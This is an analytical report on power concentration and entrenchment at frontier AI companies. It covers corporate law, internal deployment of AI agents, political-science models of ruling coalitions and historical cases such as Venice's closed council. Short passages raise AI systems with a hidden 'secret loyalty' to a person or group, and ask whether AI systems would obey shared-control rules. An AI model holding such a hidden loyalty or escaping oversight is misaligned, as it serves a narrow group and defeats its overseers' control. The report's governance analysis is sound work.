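# Power concentration and entrenchment inside organisations that control frontier AI

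## Who controls a frontier AI company, and what entrenchment means

A frontier AI company trains AI models at or near the limit of current capability. The usual examples are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a paper on global AI governance, observes that private firms make many of the most consequential choices about the technology, including what to build, how quickly, with what safeguards, and when to release it. Inside each firm, a small number of people make those choices. An organisation's ruling group is the smallest set of people whose agreement is enough to decide what the organisation does. It matters to everyone outside this group how small it is and whether anyone can still remove it.

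### The ordinary chain of authority

Under company law, shareholders elect directors, the directors appoint and dismiss the chief executive, and the chief executive and other officers run the company from day to day. Anthropic is a Delaware company, and under section 141 of the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, the board manages the business or directs those who do, unless the company's charter provides otherwise. Holders of a majority of the votes can ordinarily remove any director, with or without cause, but they cannot give the chief executive orders. According to Open Casebook, a law text, shareholders do not run the business, and every American state has an equivalent of section 141. Some major transactions need the consent of both the shareholders and the board. The board is responsible for long-term strategy and for hiring and firing executive officers, according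 to a summary published by the State of Delaware.

On paper, authority starts with the shareholders, but executives control the means of using it. They allocate the computing power, and they hire and dismiss staff. They hold the model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which anyone with enough hardware can use to run a copy. They also know before anyone else what a new system can do. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, found from public sources that the consequential go/no-go decisions still rest with senior people: chief executives, chief scientists, the officers in charge of a company's own safety rules, and safety and security committees.

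Directors learn most of what they know about the company from the people they supervise. Delaware law fully protects directors who rely in good faith on what officers and employees report. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) treat this arrangement as a principal–agent problem, in which one party acts for another but knows more and wants something slightly different. They find the same problem in every oversight relationship, including those between boards and executives and between governments and laboratories. A board with full power to dismiss a chief executive may still not learn of a reason to do so until it is too late.

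Two legal devices alter the ordinary chain of control at some AI companies. One is the public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' financial interests. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter also requires them to weigh the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct. The law firm Cooley's *Court holds Revlon duties don't apply to PBC* (2026) explains that directors of a conventional Delaware corporation may consider those people's interests only to the extent that doing so benefits stockholders financially.

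Only shareholders, not the public, can sue to enforce that duty, and they must together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, the lesser of 2% and $2 million worth. A director satisfies the duty if the decision is informed, the director has no personal interest in the matter, and some person of sound judgment would approve the result. The Delaware Court of Chancery applied this protection in July 2026, in its first ruling on the duties of directors of public benefit corporations. *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco, 2026) reports that the court dismissed other stockholders' claims over a financing that would increase investors' share of a company's stock from about 25% to nearly 85%. Because the form gives directors more discretion than it removes, who elects them matters more.

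The other device is the supervoting share, which carries more votes than an ordinary share with the same economic value. Founders use it to sell most of a company while keeping most of the votes. Anthropic has gone further. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its October application to sell shares to the public, describes a single share that has no economic rights but carries 50.1% of the votes on matters put to stockholders generally. A company owned by the seven co-founders is to hold that share. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, each founder will own about 3.2% of the main class of stock after the offering.

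Anthropic also shows that the ruling group can depend on the decision. Nobody can outvote the seven founders on an ordinary shareholder proposal, as Wise (2026) says in his headline in *Anthropic IPO Live*. But the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, generally elects and removes a majority of the directors, and the directors choose the chief executive.

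### Concentration and entrenchment

Power concentration is a fall in the number of people who must agree to important decisions. Entrenchment is a change that makes the ruling group, or the rules that favour it, harder to remove. People often use the two terms interchangeably, which causes much confusion.

Suppose a founder holds 60% of the votes, and her supervoting shares have a sunset clause, which converts them into ordinary shares on a fixed date. Until then she can elect the whole board, so power is highly concentrated, but she is only modestly entrenched because her extra votes will end on a known date. If she persuades the board and the other shareholders to delete the clause, she becomes more entrenched because she is harder to remove. Power is no more concentrated than before, since she still has 60% of the votes and the same number of people must agree to a decision.

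If five directors run a company and the shareholders can replace them at any time, power is held by a small group with no legal protection from removal. How easy the directors are to remove in practice depends on who the shareholders are. One investor with 55% of the votes can replace them quickly, while ten thousand small shareholders with the same right may never coordinate well enough to use it.

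Because people may hold a right they cannot use in practice, this report also distinguishes formal control from de facto control. Formal control is the legal right to decide, for example to elect directors or dismiss a chief executive. De facto control is the ability to get one's way in practice, regardless of legal rights. A chief executive who owns no shares has no formal control over who holds the job. But if the directors believe that dismissing the chief executive would make the best researchers leave and investors stop funding the company, they may never dare to do it. The chief executive then has de facto control over the board that is supposed to supervise them.

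Delaware law partly recognises this. Its definition of a controlling stockholder covers anyone with a majority of the votes or the right to choose a majority of the board. It also covers someone with at least a third of the votes and managerial authority, if the two together give them power equivalent to a majority holder's. A chief executive who is feared but holds no shares meets none of these tests. The special rules for deals between a company and its controller therefore do not apply to them, even though they may have the most control in practice.

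The same statute describes something close to entrenchment when it preserves the courts' power to review devices "designed or intended to deter, delay, or preclude a change of control" or a change in the board's membership. The classic device is the staggered board, in which directors sit in three groups and only one group faces election each year. Even a shareholder with every vote ordinarily needs two annual meetings to replace a majority. Unless the charter provides otherwise, shareholders can remove such directors early only for cause. Most large American companies have moved to annual elections for all directors, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, but Anthropic plans to divide its board into three groups once most of the founders have gone and their special share has ended. That would shift the protection from particular people to whoever then holds the seats.

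Entrenchment is not bad by definition. A founder who believes that investors would cut a company's safety work has an honest reason to make herself hard to remove. An opportunist could claim the same motive, and the legal documents would look alike in both cases.

De facto control is harder to observe than votes, and Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a demanding test for it. Identifiable people must be able to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, and prevent or interrupt the action while that can still change the outcome, and they must be somewhat accountable if they fail to do so. The test separates technical control, whether anyone can stop an AI system, from institutional control, whether somebody has the information, authority, independence and time to decide to stop it. Because a committee can exist without having any influence, Rosenbacke and colleagues look for evidence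 that someone has used or tested the power to stop a system, and treat an untested power as only a claim.

The test is probably too strict in one respect. Shareholders who have never dismissed a board may still restrain it, because the directors know they could be dismissed. Rosenbacke and colleagues make a similar allowance in their account of regulation, where a warning works if the recipient expects an order to follow, and they do not treat the number of stops as a score. An unused power is therefore ambiguous evidence until a dispute shows whether it is effective.

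Concentration alone therefore proves less than alarmed accounts suggest. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of the routes by which AI might cause a catastrophe, argues that anyone who infers permanent disempowerment from concentrated power must explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. For a company, this means looking beyond the 50.1% and asking whether the board, the courts, the staff and the customers could each still force a change.

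### Few companies, or few people inside a company

Market concentration concerns how many companies can train frontier models, whereas concentration inside a company concerns how many people direct it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes the market as an oligopoly in which five companies control the foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products are built. The cost of data and hardware keeps others out, and success leads to more success, since more data makes better models, which attract more users, who supply more data.

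Definitions in the field often cover both the dominance of one company and the entrenchment of a small group within a company. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which gathered the judgments of 272 experts, includes under "power centralization" the concentration of power within "certain entities or groups", which could mean either. Yet either can exist without the other. If twenty rival laboratories each had a founder whom nobody could dismiss, the market would be competitive, but the companies' leaders would be entrenched. A monopolist, by contrast, might have dispersed owners who change its leaders every few years. Breaking up a monopoly would therefore not make entrenched founders removable, and rewriting the founders' charters would not end a monopoly.

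The two kinds of concentration interact. While a company has rivals, staff, customers and investors who dislike its ruling group can take their work and money elsewhere. Their ability to leave is a check on the group even if the company's charter doesn't provide one, but it weakens as the number of rivals falls. *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a path on which both kinds grow together. On this path, one developer automates AI research and pulls far ahead, and AI systems replace its employees until very few people direct a great deal of work.

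The same profile gives reasons to doubt this path. Automated research may yield only a brief acceleration, which would let laggards catch up. Progress may also come to depend less on expensive training and more on the computing power a model uses while it answers, in which case more companies could compete at the frontier. By contrast, *The AI Risk Spectrum* calls concentration through AI infrastructure nearly impossible to reverse once established. The feedback loops it describes explain why a leader tends to stay ahead, but they do not show that nobody can overtake it.

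### Internal deployment

A company's most capable system may be one that the public cannot use. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define internal deployment as making an AI system available only within the organisation that developed it. Such a system has left development and does real work, whether or not it is later released to the public. Pistillo and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that about 30,000 agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) were working on its research and engineering at any one time in August 2026. By November, OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour.

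An AI company can put a system to work as soon as it is ready, without releasing it. The system can write code, analyse private data or help to design its own successor. A carmaker, by contrast, gains no income or power from a new car until it sells it, and the sale exposes the car to buyers, reviewers, regulators and competitors. Pistillo and colleagues cite OpenAI's use of around 10,000 coordinated agents for 88 hours to produce a machine-checked resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics. Whoever allocates the computing power can direct labour on that scale without recruiting workers or needing their agreement.

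The AI system a company uses internally can also differ from the one it sells. Kwon and Casper report that companies often do research with "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, while customers get models trained to refuse harmful requests. Staff with the right permissions may be able to rewrite a system's standing instructions or connect it to other systems, and the system itself may be able to access the company's code and launch training runs. Exclusive access means that only a few people can use the most capable systems. An AI system could also have a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve a particular person or group, which could persist after the system's release.

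Outsiders see little of how a company uses its AI internally. A public product generates complaints, press coverage and independent research even if the company doesn't cooperate, while an internal one generates none. Kwon and Casper compared the main laws and proposals as of January 2026. California's and New York's statutes both address internal use, but they leave key terms such as "extensively" undefined and call for confidential risk summaries without the underlying test data. Enforcement under the proposed federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would begin only with external release. Kwon and Casper's conclusion that internal deployment has no external accountability is a little too strong, because the state laws also require companies to report incidents. But those reports depend on what the company chooses to notice and describe, and neither law provides for independent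 verification.

In November, Pistillo and colleagues similarly found that companies disclosed how far agents had taken over their research voluntarily and sporadically, and that each company used its own measures. They fear that humans will lose control to the agents. The lack of information matters just as much if the agents obey perfectly, because outsiders who cannot see what the agents are doing cannot tell whose purposes they serve.

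### Three open questions

The claim that small ruling groups at frontier AI companies entrench themselves needs a mechanism and a record of cases to support it. In the LessWrong post *Organisation-Level Lock-In Risk Interventions*, alamerton (2025) supposes that a leadership team competitive enough to win the race will not want to give up its position afterwards, but labels the idea as conjecture after about five hours of thought. A team's ambition to win is weak evidence that it intends to stay forever, and even that intention would be weak evidence that it will succeed.

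The possible constraints on these groups are sunset clauses, trustees, nonprofit parents, published safety rules, outside auditors, courts, and employees who can refuse or leave. Each formally exists somewhere in the industry, but it is hard to tell which would stop a chief executive determined to get past it.

Control by a state differs from control by company leaders in that a government can legislate, tax and use force. Yet *Architecture Without an Architect?* argues that state authority no longer corresponds neatly to the sources of power that matter most. The United States has shown through its export controls on advanced chips that it can restrict access to computing power. But its January 2025 controls on the weights of certain advanced models were part of a rule that the next administration declined to enforce. The boundary between company and state control can also break down in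 two ways. In a state takeover of a company, a government takes control of the company, its models or its computing power by law, contract or force. In a seizure of the state, a group takes government power outside lawful procedure, as in a coup.

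## Why a ruling group tends to keep its position: four models

People at the top of an organisation often stay there, and four explanations for this are relevant to AI companies. Members may come to depend on their leaders' skill. Supporters may have too much to lose by switching to a rival. Allies may hold together because each fears being removed in the next purge. Or a team that fought hard to win a race may refuse to give up what it won. Only this last explanation was originally about AI companies, and it is by far the least developed.

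### Michels's iron law of oligarchy

In *Political Parties* (1911), the sociologist Robert Michels asked why a few officials ran Europe's socialist parties even though those parties demanded democracy elsewhere. Jacobin's *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy* (2024) recounts that his case study was the German Social Democratic Party, the first socialist party in the world to reach a million members. Michels had been an active member from 1902 to 1907.

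The book extracts in *Oligarchy* (Michels, 1970) begin with the practical need to delegate. Ten thousand members cannot meet often, hear one speaker or settle every dispute together. At first they control their delegates closely. Italian farm workers' leagues required a chief to win four-fifths of the votes, and he could not open wage negotiations without written authorisation signed by every member. Many early English trade unions chose delegates by rotation or by lot.

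These controls lapse as the work gets harder. A union that negotiates over law and wages needs officials who understand both, and it cannot pick them by lot. The German party helped set up a school in Berlin in 1906 to train such officials. Of the 141 students in 1910–11, 52 already worked for the labour movement, 49 found jobs in it as soon as they finished, and 40 went back to manual labour. Michels thought such schools widened the gap between leaders and members, although nobody intended it.

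Members then find that they cannot easily replace the people they elected, because everyone else has a day job and does not know how the party machine works. Michels thought that being indispensable was a leader's main source of power, and he noticed that leaders used it by resigning or threatening to resign. When a member of the General Association of German Workers proposed a change to its rules in 1864, its president, Ferdinand Lassalle, threatened to resign, and the association expelled the critic. In May 1906, 24 of the 27 socialist deputies in the Italian parliament resigned over a disagreement with their own members about the general strike. Voters re-elected all but three of them.

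Leaders also controlled what members read. They pressed dissenting colleagues to give up independent journals and publish in the official party press, where the majority's leaders decided what appeared. In some German districts, leaders took turns nominating one another as delegates to party congresses, and members rarely objected. Michels estimated that only between a thirtieth and a tenth of the party's voters joined a local branch, and fewer still went to meetings. An executive committee of about half a dozen people headed the party. He summarised his argument as "Who says organization, says oligarchy."

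Michels's account of dependence applies well to companies, but his account of democratic decline adds little because a company does not begin as a democracy. His account implies that directors rely more on executives for information as the executives' tenure lengthens and the work becomes more technical. A chief executive who hints at leaving is using Lassalle's method. AI could make directors less dependent on what executives choose to report if directors could put their own questions to the company's best system, with full access to its records. If only the executives had such access, the directors would depend on them more.

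The "law" has serious weaknesses. It rests largely on one party, and Michels believed that Germans were unusually ready to take orders, which makes a German party a poor basis for a rule about all organisations. He also interpreted events in ways that left little that could count as evidence against the law. He treated leaders' concessions to members as manoeuvres to keep out younger rivals. When miners in the Ruhr struck in 1905 against their union leaders' wishes, he attributed the strike to a misunderstanding, because the leaders had spent months threatening one. Later researchers have looked for organisations that break the rule, and this report covers their findings with the historical cases.

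Michels's most important concession about entrenchment is that a party can change its leaders, even though it cannot do without them. New leaders rise from the ranks and threaten the old ones, who try to absorb them. The German party and the unions, for instance, took charge of a socialist youth movement by taking eight of the twelve seats on its central committee. Michels's argument therefore gives good support to the claim that a few people will rule a large organisation, but much weaker support to the claim that the same few will keep ruling it. He also thought that education makes members better at controlling leaders, and that leaders of the well-to-do never have as much freedom as leaders of the poor. By that reasoning, his law should apply less strongly in a company full of well-paid researchers.

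### Selectorate theory and the price of loyalty

Michels's members put up with their leaders because they cannot manage without them. In selectorate theory, supporters stay with a leader because switching to a rival is a bad gamble, even if the rival would do the job equally well. *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), by the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors, sets out the theory. *Policy Failure and Political Survival* (2020) defines its two basic quantities. The selectorate, S, is the set of people with a say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition, W, is the smallest set of people whose support the leader needs to stay in power.

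The winning coalition differs slightly from a ruling group, because a majority of directors may be enough to keep a chief executive in office without deciding much of what he does. But in a talk published as Growth Lab's *Political Favoritism and Regime Stability* (2022), Bueno de Mesquita applies the theory to all organisations, companies as well as states, and gives shareholders as an example of people with a legal say.

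A stripped-down case shows how it works. Suppose that a leader controls resources worth R and can spend them only on payments to supporters. A challenger tries to lure one supporter away. The best he can offer is to share out everything, which gives each member of his new coalition R/W. But he needs only W people out of S, and he cannot guarantee that the defector will be among them. If everyone in the selectorate is equally likely to get a place, the defector's chance is W/S. What the defector can expect is therefore

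(W/S) × (R/W) = R/S.

The leader can keep each supporter loyal by paying them R/S or slightly more. Paying all W supporters costs W × R/S, which leaves the leader with R(1 − W/S).

| Selectorate (S) | Winning coalition (W) | Each supporter receives | Leader keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 500 | 0.1% of R | 50% of R |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.1% of R | 99% of R |
| 20 | 10 | 5% of R | 50% of R |

With a selectorate of 1,000, a leader who needs 500 supporters keeps half of the resources, and one who needs ten keeps 99%. Each supporter gets a thousandth of the resources in both cases. A place in the smaller coalition is worth more, but a defector is less likely to get one from the challenger, and the two effects cancel exactly. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors call this a norm of loyalty, meaning that a leader has to do less to keep a supporter when more people could take that supporter's place.

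The simplest omission is public goods, meaning benefits that everyone enjoys whether or not they support the leader. In a company these might be a rising share price or a good reputation. *Institutions, Incentives, and Power* (2019), a set of lecture slides, includes them. Solving its equations shows that the leader keeps R(1 − W/S) − W ln(S/W), where ln is the natural logarithm. The extra term, W ln(S/W), appears because the leader has to compensate supporters for providing fewer public goods than the challenger would. If R is 10,000 and S is 1,000, the leader keeps 46.5% with 500 supporters and 98.5% with ten. With these numbers, leaving out public goods changes the results only slightly.

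The assumption about promises matters far more. In the model, the leader's current supporters are sure of their places, but the challenger cannot make binding promises to anyone. If he could sign a binding contract with ten named people, each would expect R/W instead of R/S, and the leader would have to spend everything to keep them. A researcher who leaves one AI company for another has an employment contract and perhaps a grant of shares, both of which a court will enforce, while a general who plots a coup cannot sue his fellow plotters if they cheat him. For that reason alone, a company's leader should have to pay more for loyalty than a dictator does.

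The simplified case also leaves out principle, friendship and the option of leaving the organisation. It treats supporters as interchangeable, assumes that they do not bargain as a bloc, and covers only a single contest. In the talk, Bueno de Mesquita says that over time the leader learns who is reliable and drops the rest. Those who survive several reshuffles become more confident of keeping their places, so the leader can pay them less. If this is right, a long-serving leader becomes harder to remove without any change in the rules, and the organisation's charter would not reveal this kind of entrenchment.

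The record of dictators fits the theory only in part. An Independent Institute review of the 2003 book notes that autocrats stay in office roughly twice as long as democratic leaders, as one would expect if small coalitions are cheap to keep. But a leader who always pays supporters just enough should never fall to them. *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) cites an estimate that coups removed 205 of 303 authoritarian rulers between 1945 and 2002. Bueno de Mesquita answers that if a threat materialises, the leader made a mistake. That may be true, but if leaders make mistakes this often, the theory explains what they try to do better than it predicts whether they will survive. Egorov and Sonin warn against treating such models, which are tools for study, as descriptions of actual dictatorships.

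It is also hard to say who belongs in S and W. *Power Tool or Dull Blade?* questions whether the two concepts are useful in authoritarian systems where formal institutions for transferring power are absent or do not matter. De facto control of a company raises the same difficulty. A chief executive's selectorate might be all the shareholders, the directors, or the few dozen people whose departure would cripple the company. The leader's share depends entirely on which group one counts, and the theory does not specify which.

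This affects the most common application of the theory to AI, the argument that a ruler could manage with a smaller coalition if AI systems did the coalition's work. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how AI could erode human influence, points out that even totalitarian states need people to staff their security services. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) likewise mentions the coalition of supporters that administers a state and prevents uprisings. A forum post, *On selectorate theory and the narrowing window*, concludes that with smaller coalitions, political systems would favour ever smaller groups at everyone else's expense.

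The conclusion follows only if W shrinks faster than S. As the table shows, a leader who needs ten people and can find them only among twenty keeps no more than one who needs 500 out of 1,000. The first situation could well arise at an AI company. If automation left the company dependent on ten engineers and only twenty people in the world had the necessary skill, those engineers could demand a great deal, but the leader could ignore them if any of a thousand people could take their places. The remaining people's bargaining power therefore depends on how easily the leader can replace them, as well as on how many are left. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) supports the point about replacement with a formal model in which groups have less bargaining power when their members can stand in for one another.

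A leader may also change who is in the coalition. The political scientist José Kaire argues in *Strong economies, strongman leaders* (2026) that new sources of wealth let an autocrat bring in new allies and weaken established elites. He suspects that this is happening in China, where Xi Jinping has placed oversight of AI close to his inner circle and the state has promoted firms that share his priorities, but he says nobody yet knows how far it goes. Similarly, a company's chief executive could use income from a new system to stop depending on an old investor.

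According to Bueno de Mesquita, leaders always prefer a smaller coalition, but a leader who expects a mass uprising may do better to share power than to fight. He gives Jerry Rawlings of Ghana as the classic example. Outside pressure can therefore widen a ruling group even when everyone in it is selfish, provided the pressure is strong enough for the leader to anticipate it.

### Why a coalition may stop purging its members

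Selectorate theory treats supporters as equals, but the people around a leader differ in strength and can turn on one another. According to Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, the economist Gordon Tullock thought a junta would lose its members one at a time, through failed or successful plots, until one man ruled alone. Their own model, in *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008), shows why this process can stop earlier.

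Each member of a group has a known, fixed amount of power. Any subgroup with more than half of the total can expel the rest, who never return. Nobody can make a binding promise. Members want first to survive, and then to have the largest possible share of the remaining power. A coalition is stable if no part of it is both strong enough to expel the others and stable itself.

Two members of unequal strength can never form a stable coalition, because the stronger will expel the weaker. In a group of four members with power 3, 4, 5 and 10, the strongest outweighs any two of the others, whose combined power is at most 9. Anyone who joins him, alone or with one other member, can therefore expect him to expel them afterwards. The other three have a combined power of 12, which is enough to expel him.

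The three then stay together out of fear, without needing to trust each other. Any two could expel the third, since even 3 and 4 together outweigh 5. But the stronger of those two would then expel the weaker, so the weaker member of any pair refuses to join a plot. Only the strongest person in the original group loses his place.

Suppose the member with 5 had 8 instead. The three weaker members could still expel the strongest, with 15 against 10. But the member with 8 would then outweigh the other two, who have only 7 between them, and would expel them as soon as the strongest was gone. The two weakest members foresee this, so they refuse to take part.

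Under the model's assumptions, the group settles on the members with 3, 8 and 10. This trio is stable because no member has more power than the other two combined, and together they can easily expel the member with 4. The members with 8 and 10 could have kept him and expelled the member with 3 instead, but each holds a larger share of the trio's power with the weaker partner. One member's gain in power has therefore saved the strongest member from expulsion and led to the expulsion of the member with 4, whose own power did not change.

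In this model, control of an AI workforce would count as power that needs no allies. In an ordinary organisation, much of a person's power depends on other people's willingness to follow, which they can withdraw. If the member with 10 had sole command of AI systems worth another 3, he would have 13 against the others' 12. He could expel all of them without a partner, so fear of the next purge would no longer restrain anyone. The threshold is having more power than everyone else combined. Below it, added power can even endanger its owner, as it did for the member with 10 in the original example.

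AI could also undermine a stable coalition by changing its members' power after they had agreed to share it. In the coalition of members with 3, 4 and 5, if the member with 5 could quietly take charge of AI systems worth 3, he would have 8 and could expel the other two. The other two would therefore have good reason to insist at the start that no one could direct the systems alone, for instance by requiring two people's approval for major instructions. The systems would then add to the group's power without making any member stronger relative to the others. This arrangement would work only if the systems really obeyed it, which is as much a technical matter as a legal one.

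The model's assumptions fit a junta better than a company. Executives who lose a power struggle can sue, sell their shares or strengthen a competitor by joining it. Courts can enforce promises that the model assumes are unenforceable. The results are also sensitive to small errors in estimating power, and nobody knows exactly how much power a chief scientist has compared with a major investor. A trio with powers of 3, 4 and 6 is stable, but one with powers of 3, 4 and 8 is not, and insiders who misjudge the difference may start a purge that they lose.

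Even so, the stable coalition resembles real politics in some ways. Egorov and Sonin report that many nondemocratic regimes consist of factions that cannot defeat one another, and that a single unconstrained ruler is often not the norm. A small ruling group at an AI company therefore need not shrink to one person. This should not reassure outsiders much, because a group whose members are afraid to remove one another can stay in place for a long time.

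### The team that wins the race

Formation Research, an organisation concerned with the risk that AI could lock in bad outcomes, puts the wish to keep power at the centre of its model, while the three models above take it for granted or treat it as secondary. In the organisation's April 2025 post, alamerton describes five steps by which a leading AI company might keep its lead indefinitely, but calls the post conjecture and speculation. The company makes decisions that give it a decisive strategic advantage. It uses this advantage to become the chief decision-maker in its field, then makes the field's rules. Power is now concentrated, and the situation can continue without end.

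The step to a decisive advantage depends on using the term loosely. The post takes it from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who uses it to mean superiority great enough for complete world domination. But in the post's example, a company called "Anthropenmic" achieves it by having the best model and being most users' first choice. That is market leadership, which a better product can end. The company also needs luck to get there, so the example cannot show that winners are usually the most competitive teams.

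A leader could more plausibly turn its lead into command of the whole field if it used that lead to acquire something rivals cannot copy. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that frontier companies or countries could make a temporary advantage permanent by seizing sources of power that nobody has yet exploited, but the post names no such source. Without one, the leader could lose customers and competitors could catch up.

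Making the rules also has a modest meaning in the example, where the company's choices about its product become the default for everyone who uses it. This gives the company real influence, but a legislature can still regulate the product, and a competition authority can still break up the company. To escape the law, the company would need some hold over the state, and the post does not explain how it would get one.

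Power is then concentrated almost by definition, but this concerns the company's place in its market, not who holds power inside it. On who holds power inside the company, the post relies on a conjecture that a team competitive enough to win will want to stay, and on a claim that executive teams change little over the years. It gives no examples, and some founders sell their companies and some executives leave to start new ones. A team that did want to stay would still need the votes, allies or indispensable skills that the other models describe.

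The post's suggestion that companies tend to replace executives whose decisions do not fit with their colleagues' is stronger than its main argument. If it is right, it would explain how a leadership group could keep the same outlook and aims after its original members had left. The claim could be tested by examining whom companies dismiss and promote.

The last step, from holding power for a long time to holding it forever, is the most speculative. Human executives age, quarrel and die, so the post imagines replacing them with AI systems or with digital emulations of themselves, whose aims would not drift because computers can detect and correct errors in stored data. Error correction would preserve whatever aims the systems had, including any their makers had put in by mistake. And if AI systems made the company's decisions, the people who had won the race would keep their position only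 as long as they controlled those systems.

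## What the record shows about small groups that gained a powerful position

Small groups that gain a powerful position often keep it, but what lasts differs from case to case. In medieval Venice, a set of families kept their seats in government for generations. The wartime leaders of American atomic energy lost control soon after the war, but the secrecy they had worked under became law. The Bell System kept its US telephone monopoly for decades, until the government broke it up. None of these cases closely resembles an AI company, so they are more useful for learning how a group held on to or lost control than for estimating the odds that another group will do the same.

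### Wikis and a printers' union

Michels's theory that a few leaders come to dominate voluntary organisations is hard to test on political parties, because nobody records much of what happens inside them. Wikis, websites that volunteers write and edit together, record every change. *Laboratories of Oligarchy?* (Shaw and Hill, 2014) used the complete edit histories of 683 of the largest wikis hosted by Wikia, from the company's founding in 2004 to April 2010. Anybody could open an account on these sites, and many had little formal bureaucracy.

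Shaw and Hill studied how the position of administrators, the users with formal authority, changed as wikis grew. Each time the number of registered contributors grew by a factor of about 2.7 (assuming the study used natural logarithms), the odds that a wiki would add an administrator in a given week fell by 19%. Administrators also made more of the edits to the pages used to run the site, after accounting for the total number of such edits. They also reversed more edits by experienced contributors, who were probably the people best placed to challenge them.

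The direction of these effects is more reliable than their size. Shaw and Hill estimate that a 1% increase in accounts was associated with 3% more administrative edits by administrators and 5% more reversals of experienced contributors' work. If reversals rose another 5% with each further 1% increase in accounts, doubling the number of accounts would multiply reversals about thirtyfold, which is hard to believe.

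The results are good evidence that early administrators kept authority to themselves, but weaker evidence that nobody could remove them, because none of the three measures counts how often administrators lost their posts. A wiki with enough administrators may not need more, and some of the reversed edits were probably mistakes. Volunteers could leave at any time without losing pay, yet authority still narrowed, so the freedom to leave does not guarantee open leadership. Some wikis were much more democratic than others, and Shaw and Hill leave the reason to future research. *Deconstructing written rules and hierarchy in peer produced software communities* (2022) reports that it was still unclear whether open-source software projects follow the same pattern.

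The standard counterexample to Michels is the International Typographical Union, which represented North American printers. Two parties within the union competed for its top offices, and sitting leaders sometimes lost. Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman studied the union for several years and published *Union Democracy* in 1956. AcaWiki's summary of the book describes it as an extended rebuttal of the iron law.

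Lipset and his co-authors gave several reasons why this competition lasted. Strong local unions had founded the national one and kept much of their independence, so an opposition always had somewhere to organise. Printers often worked at night and spent their free time with one another in clubs that the leaders did not run, where they learned about union politics and got to know possible candidates. A defeated officer could go back to printing without losing much income or standing, and so had less reason to cling to office.

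Lipset chose this union because it already seemed to contradict Michels. *The young Lipset on the iron law of oligarchy* (McGovern, 2010) traces Lipset's interest to his days as a student socialist, when he wanted to know why left-wing governments often failed to carry out major social reforms. A single exception is enough to refute an iron law, but not a tendency. The union's example is also hard for an AI company to copy, because its chief executive would give up far more by stepping down than a union officer who went back to setting type.

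### How Venice closed its council

The most detailed evidence of a ruling group changing the rules to protect itself comes from Venice. From 1172 its parliament of rich merchants, later known as the Great Council, restrained the doge, the head of state. Long-distance trade kept producing new rich merchants. Under a contract called the *colleganza*, an investor at home supplied the capital and a travelling merchant made the voyage for a share of the profit, so even someone with no money of his own could grow rich.

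Puga and Trefler (2014), in *International Trade and Institutional Change*, grouped 8,178 names on the council's surviving membership lists into families to see who gained and lost seats between 1261 and 1296. At the start, 162 families had seats, and 21 of them held half the seats. By the mid-1290s, 47 of the 162 had no seats left, and 50 new families held 13% of the seats. Even some great families lost ground, including the Faliers, who had provided two doges and fell from sixth place to seventeenth.

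The old families tried to secure their seats permanently. Four motions failed between 1286 and 1296, but in February 1297 the families won a vote that gave control of admissions to a smaller body, the Council of Forty, which older families dominated. Anyone who had sat in the Great Council during the previous four years needed only 12 of the 40 votes to return. From June 1310, a new member needed 30 of the 40 votes and a two-thirds majority of the Great Council. The council stopped electing new members in 1319 and made seats hereditary in 1323.

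After that, very few families lost their place. Families left the council at a rate of 1.2% a year before the closure, but at only 0.14% a year between 1323 and 1500, even though the plague of 1348 killed many Venetians. Puga and Trefler take the earlier rate as a sign that families used to lose their seats for political reasons as well as by dying out.

The closure enlarged the council from an average of 415 members before 1297 to about 950 by 1323, because the old families admitted people who might otherwise have overthrown them. Of the 257 families on the council in 1323, 107 had held no seat in 1293–96. Power on the council was therefore less concentrated, by number of seats, when it became most entrenched. An AI company could do something similar by adding directors or trustees while making all of them harder to remove.

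Some people outside the council turned to violence. In 1300 a commoner named Boccono and eleven associates forced their way into the council chamber while armed supporters waited in the square. The authorities had learned of the plot from an overheard conversation, and they executed all twelve that night. An armed rising in June 1310 failed after a defector revealed it and a storm kept two groups of rebels from coordinating. Within a month Venice created the Council of Ten, a security body with a secret membership drawn from the most powerful families. It did not answer to the Great Council, and in 1319 it created its own police force. Puga and Trefler interpret the revolts as a response to the closure, although some historians blame personal grievances or feuds between clans.

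The nobles then used their political position to take over the best trade. The state took charge of the galley convoys that carried silk, spices and bullion, and auctioned the use of each ship only to nobles. A law of 1324 barred merchants from shipping goods worth more than their assessed wealth, which shut out the poor. Puga and Trefler found 381 surviving colleganza contracts from 1073 to 1342 and checked whether the merchants' families had sat on the council. Commoners took part in 51% of the contracts from 1241 to 1261, 27% of those from 1310 to 1323, and one of the 34 from 1324 onwards.

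No contracts survive from 1262 to 1309, and later ones might come from notaries with richer clients. Puga and Trefler therefore looked separately at the contracts of Felice de Merlis, a priest who worked as a notary both before and after the law. Commoners appear in 7 of his 44 contracts from 1317–23 and in only one of his 34 later ones. Commoners could still trade on less profitable routes.

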